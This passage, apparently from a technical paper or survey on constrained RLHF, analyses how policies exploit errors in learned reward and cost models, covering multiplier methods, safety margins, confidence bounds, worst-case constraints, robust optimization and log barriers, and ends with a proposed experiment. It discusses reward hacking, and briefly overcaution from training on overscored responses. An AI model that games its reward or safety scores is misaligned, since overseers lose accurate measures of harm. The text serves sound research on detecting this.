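Training kept the learned reward near this threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. This is possible because responses with the same learned reward can differ in true quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to show where overoptimization begins. They also found that training was less stable and attribute this to the Lagrangian approach.

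They also criticized the way the original method bounds its multipliers. ξ-PPO sets the multiplier to tanh(ξ), which always lies between −1 and 1, and adjusts ξ during training. The tanh curve is almost flat near either bound, with a slope of 0.19 when the multiplier is 0.9. In the original algorithm, this slope reduces both the change in ξ and the resulting change in the multiplier, so at 0.9 the multiplier moves about 28 times more slowly than it would near zero.

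This matters most when training has few updates, as it did in the 2025 experiments because of their large batches. The multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint, so Dai, Chen and colleagues replaced the tanh function with clipping between −1 and 1. The original experiments had a similar problem when multiplier updates used strong momentum. Clipping removes the delay caused by tanh but not the mismatch between measured and true reward.

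Their own method, BSPO, is instead designed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, by assigning a very low value to tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data. In their tests, both the learned and the gold reward kept rising, and BSPO achieved the highest gold reward. But the method depends on the reward model being accurate on familiar text, and keyword errors can occur there too.

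### Safety margins and high-confidence limits

The simplest response to measurement error is a stricter limit. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit on measured cost must be lowered by about 0.49 so that a policy whose true cost is exactly at the original limit has only a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tries ten such policies, the limit must be lowered by about 0.77 to keep the chance that any of them passes at 5%.

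A fixed margin is less effective against errors that training can exploit. Tightening the limit usually makes the trade-off between reward and cost steeper, which raises the multiplier λ. In the earlier calculation, raising λ from 1 to 1.2 increases the shift from 0.9 to 1.08. This increase would cancel 0.18 units of the added margin, because the policy would select more strongly for responses whose cost is underestimated.

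A policy passes a high-confidence limit only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit, so the required margin shrinks as the amount of data grows. If the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 2, a one-sided 95% bound is about 0.33 above the measured average with 100 responses and 0.033 with 10,000. The test needs responses that were not used in training or selection. Repeated testing also weakens it. If ten policies have a true cost exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 40%.

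With more data, the bound approaches the policy's average score under the cost model, including any error in that model. A developer needs independent judgments to bound actual harm. For example, CS-RLHF's cost model accepted 898 responses, of which 56 were unsafe. If those responses are representative, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.6% on the unsafe share. This bound applies to the tested policy and might not hold after further training.

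### Limits on the worst responses

One kind of distributional constraint limits the average cost of the worst 10% of prompts. In the earlier example, that average is +8, so the policy would violate the constraint even though its overall average is −0.1.

Measuring rare events takes many more samples. A developer who wants 100 responses from the worst 1% needs to sample 10,000. Selecting the worst responses also makes the cost model's errors matter more, because the responses with the highest measured costs include harmless ones that the model scored too high. Training on these can make the policy overcautious. A harmful response with a measured cost of −1 never appears among the worst responses, so the constraint does nothing to discourage it.

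### Robust optimization over correlated measures

Another approach assumes that the measured reward is only correlated with the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the measured reward under a reference policy. It then trains a policy to do well under the worst of them.

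Their result also applies to costs if the signs are reversed. Let c be the measured cost, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let m be its average under the new policy. The true cost, in units of its own standard deviation, then rises by at most

rm + √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²).

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It grows quickly when the new policy favours responses that were rare under the reference policy. When r = 0.8 and m = −1, meaning the measured cost has fallen by one standard deviation, the bound on the true cost depends on χ². If χ² is 1, the true cost must have fallen by at least 0.8, but if χ² is 4, it may have risen by as much as 0.24.

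For language models, this bound can quickly become loose. The χ² divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 5 means a χ² divergence of at least 147. With the same r and m, the bound then allows the true cost to rise by more than six standard deviations. It guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below about 2.8, which requires a KL divergence below about 1.3.

In tests on five environments, the policies trained by Liu, Sun and Zheng had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalized distance from the reference policy. They also achieved higher average rewards with less variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst case covered only rewards that satisfied the assumed correlation. A developer would need trusted labels to estimate that correlation, and the guarantee could fail if the estimate were too high.

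### Why a barrier cannot repair the measure

A log barrier keeps the policy inside the measured limit, but its implied multiplier acts on the same safety scores as a learned multiplier. The policy therefore still favours responses that score as safer than they are, nearly as strongly as it would with a learned multiplier.

In the earlier calculation, the error shifts the average by 0.9. A barrier weight of 0.01 and an implied multiplier of 1 leave a measured margin of only 0.01, so the true cost would still be 0.89 above the limit. A stronger barrier would increase the margin, but the developer would need to know the size of the error to choose how strong to make it.

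Even ZO-LBPG, which uses human judgments instead of a cost model, cannot correct for harms that the judges miss every time.

### Testing for exploitation at the limit

The 2025 reimplementation comes closest to testing for exploitation at a limit. In that experiment, the learned reward stayed near its threshold while the gold reward changed. But the experiment constrained a reward, not a safety cost, and did not compare active and inactive constraints, so its results cannot distinguish an effect of the constraint from general reward hacking or unstable training. Yao and colleagues' experiment cannot make this distinction either, because it used no limit.

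A direct test could use a large gold cost model to label data for a smaller one. Researchers would then train policies under the smaller model with several limits, along with a comparison policy whose limit is inactive. They would need to match the policies' KL divergences, then subtract measured cost from gold cost on fresh responses. If this difference grew with the multiplier, it would be evidence that the active limit encouraged exploitation. Repeating the test with a barrier at the same measured cost would show whether the barrier reduces exploitation or, as the calculation above suggests, leaves it almost unchanged.
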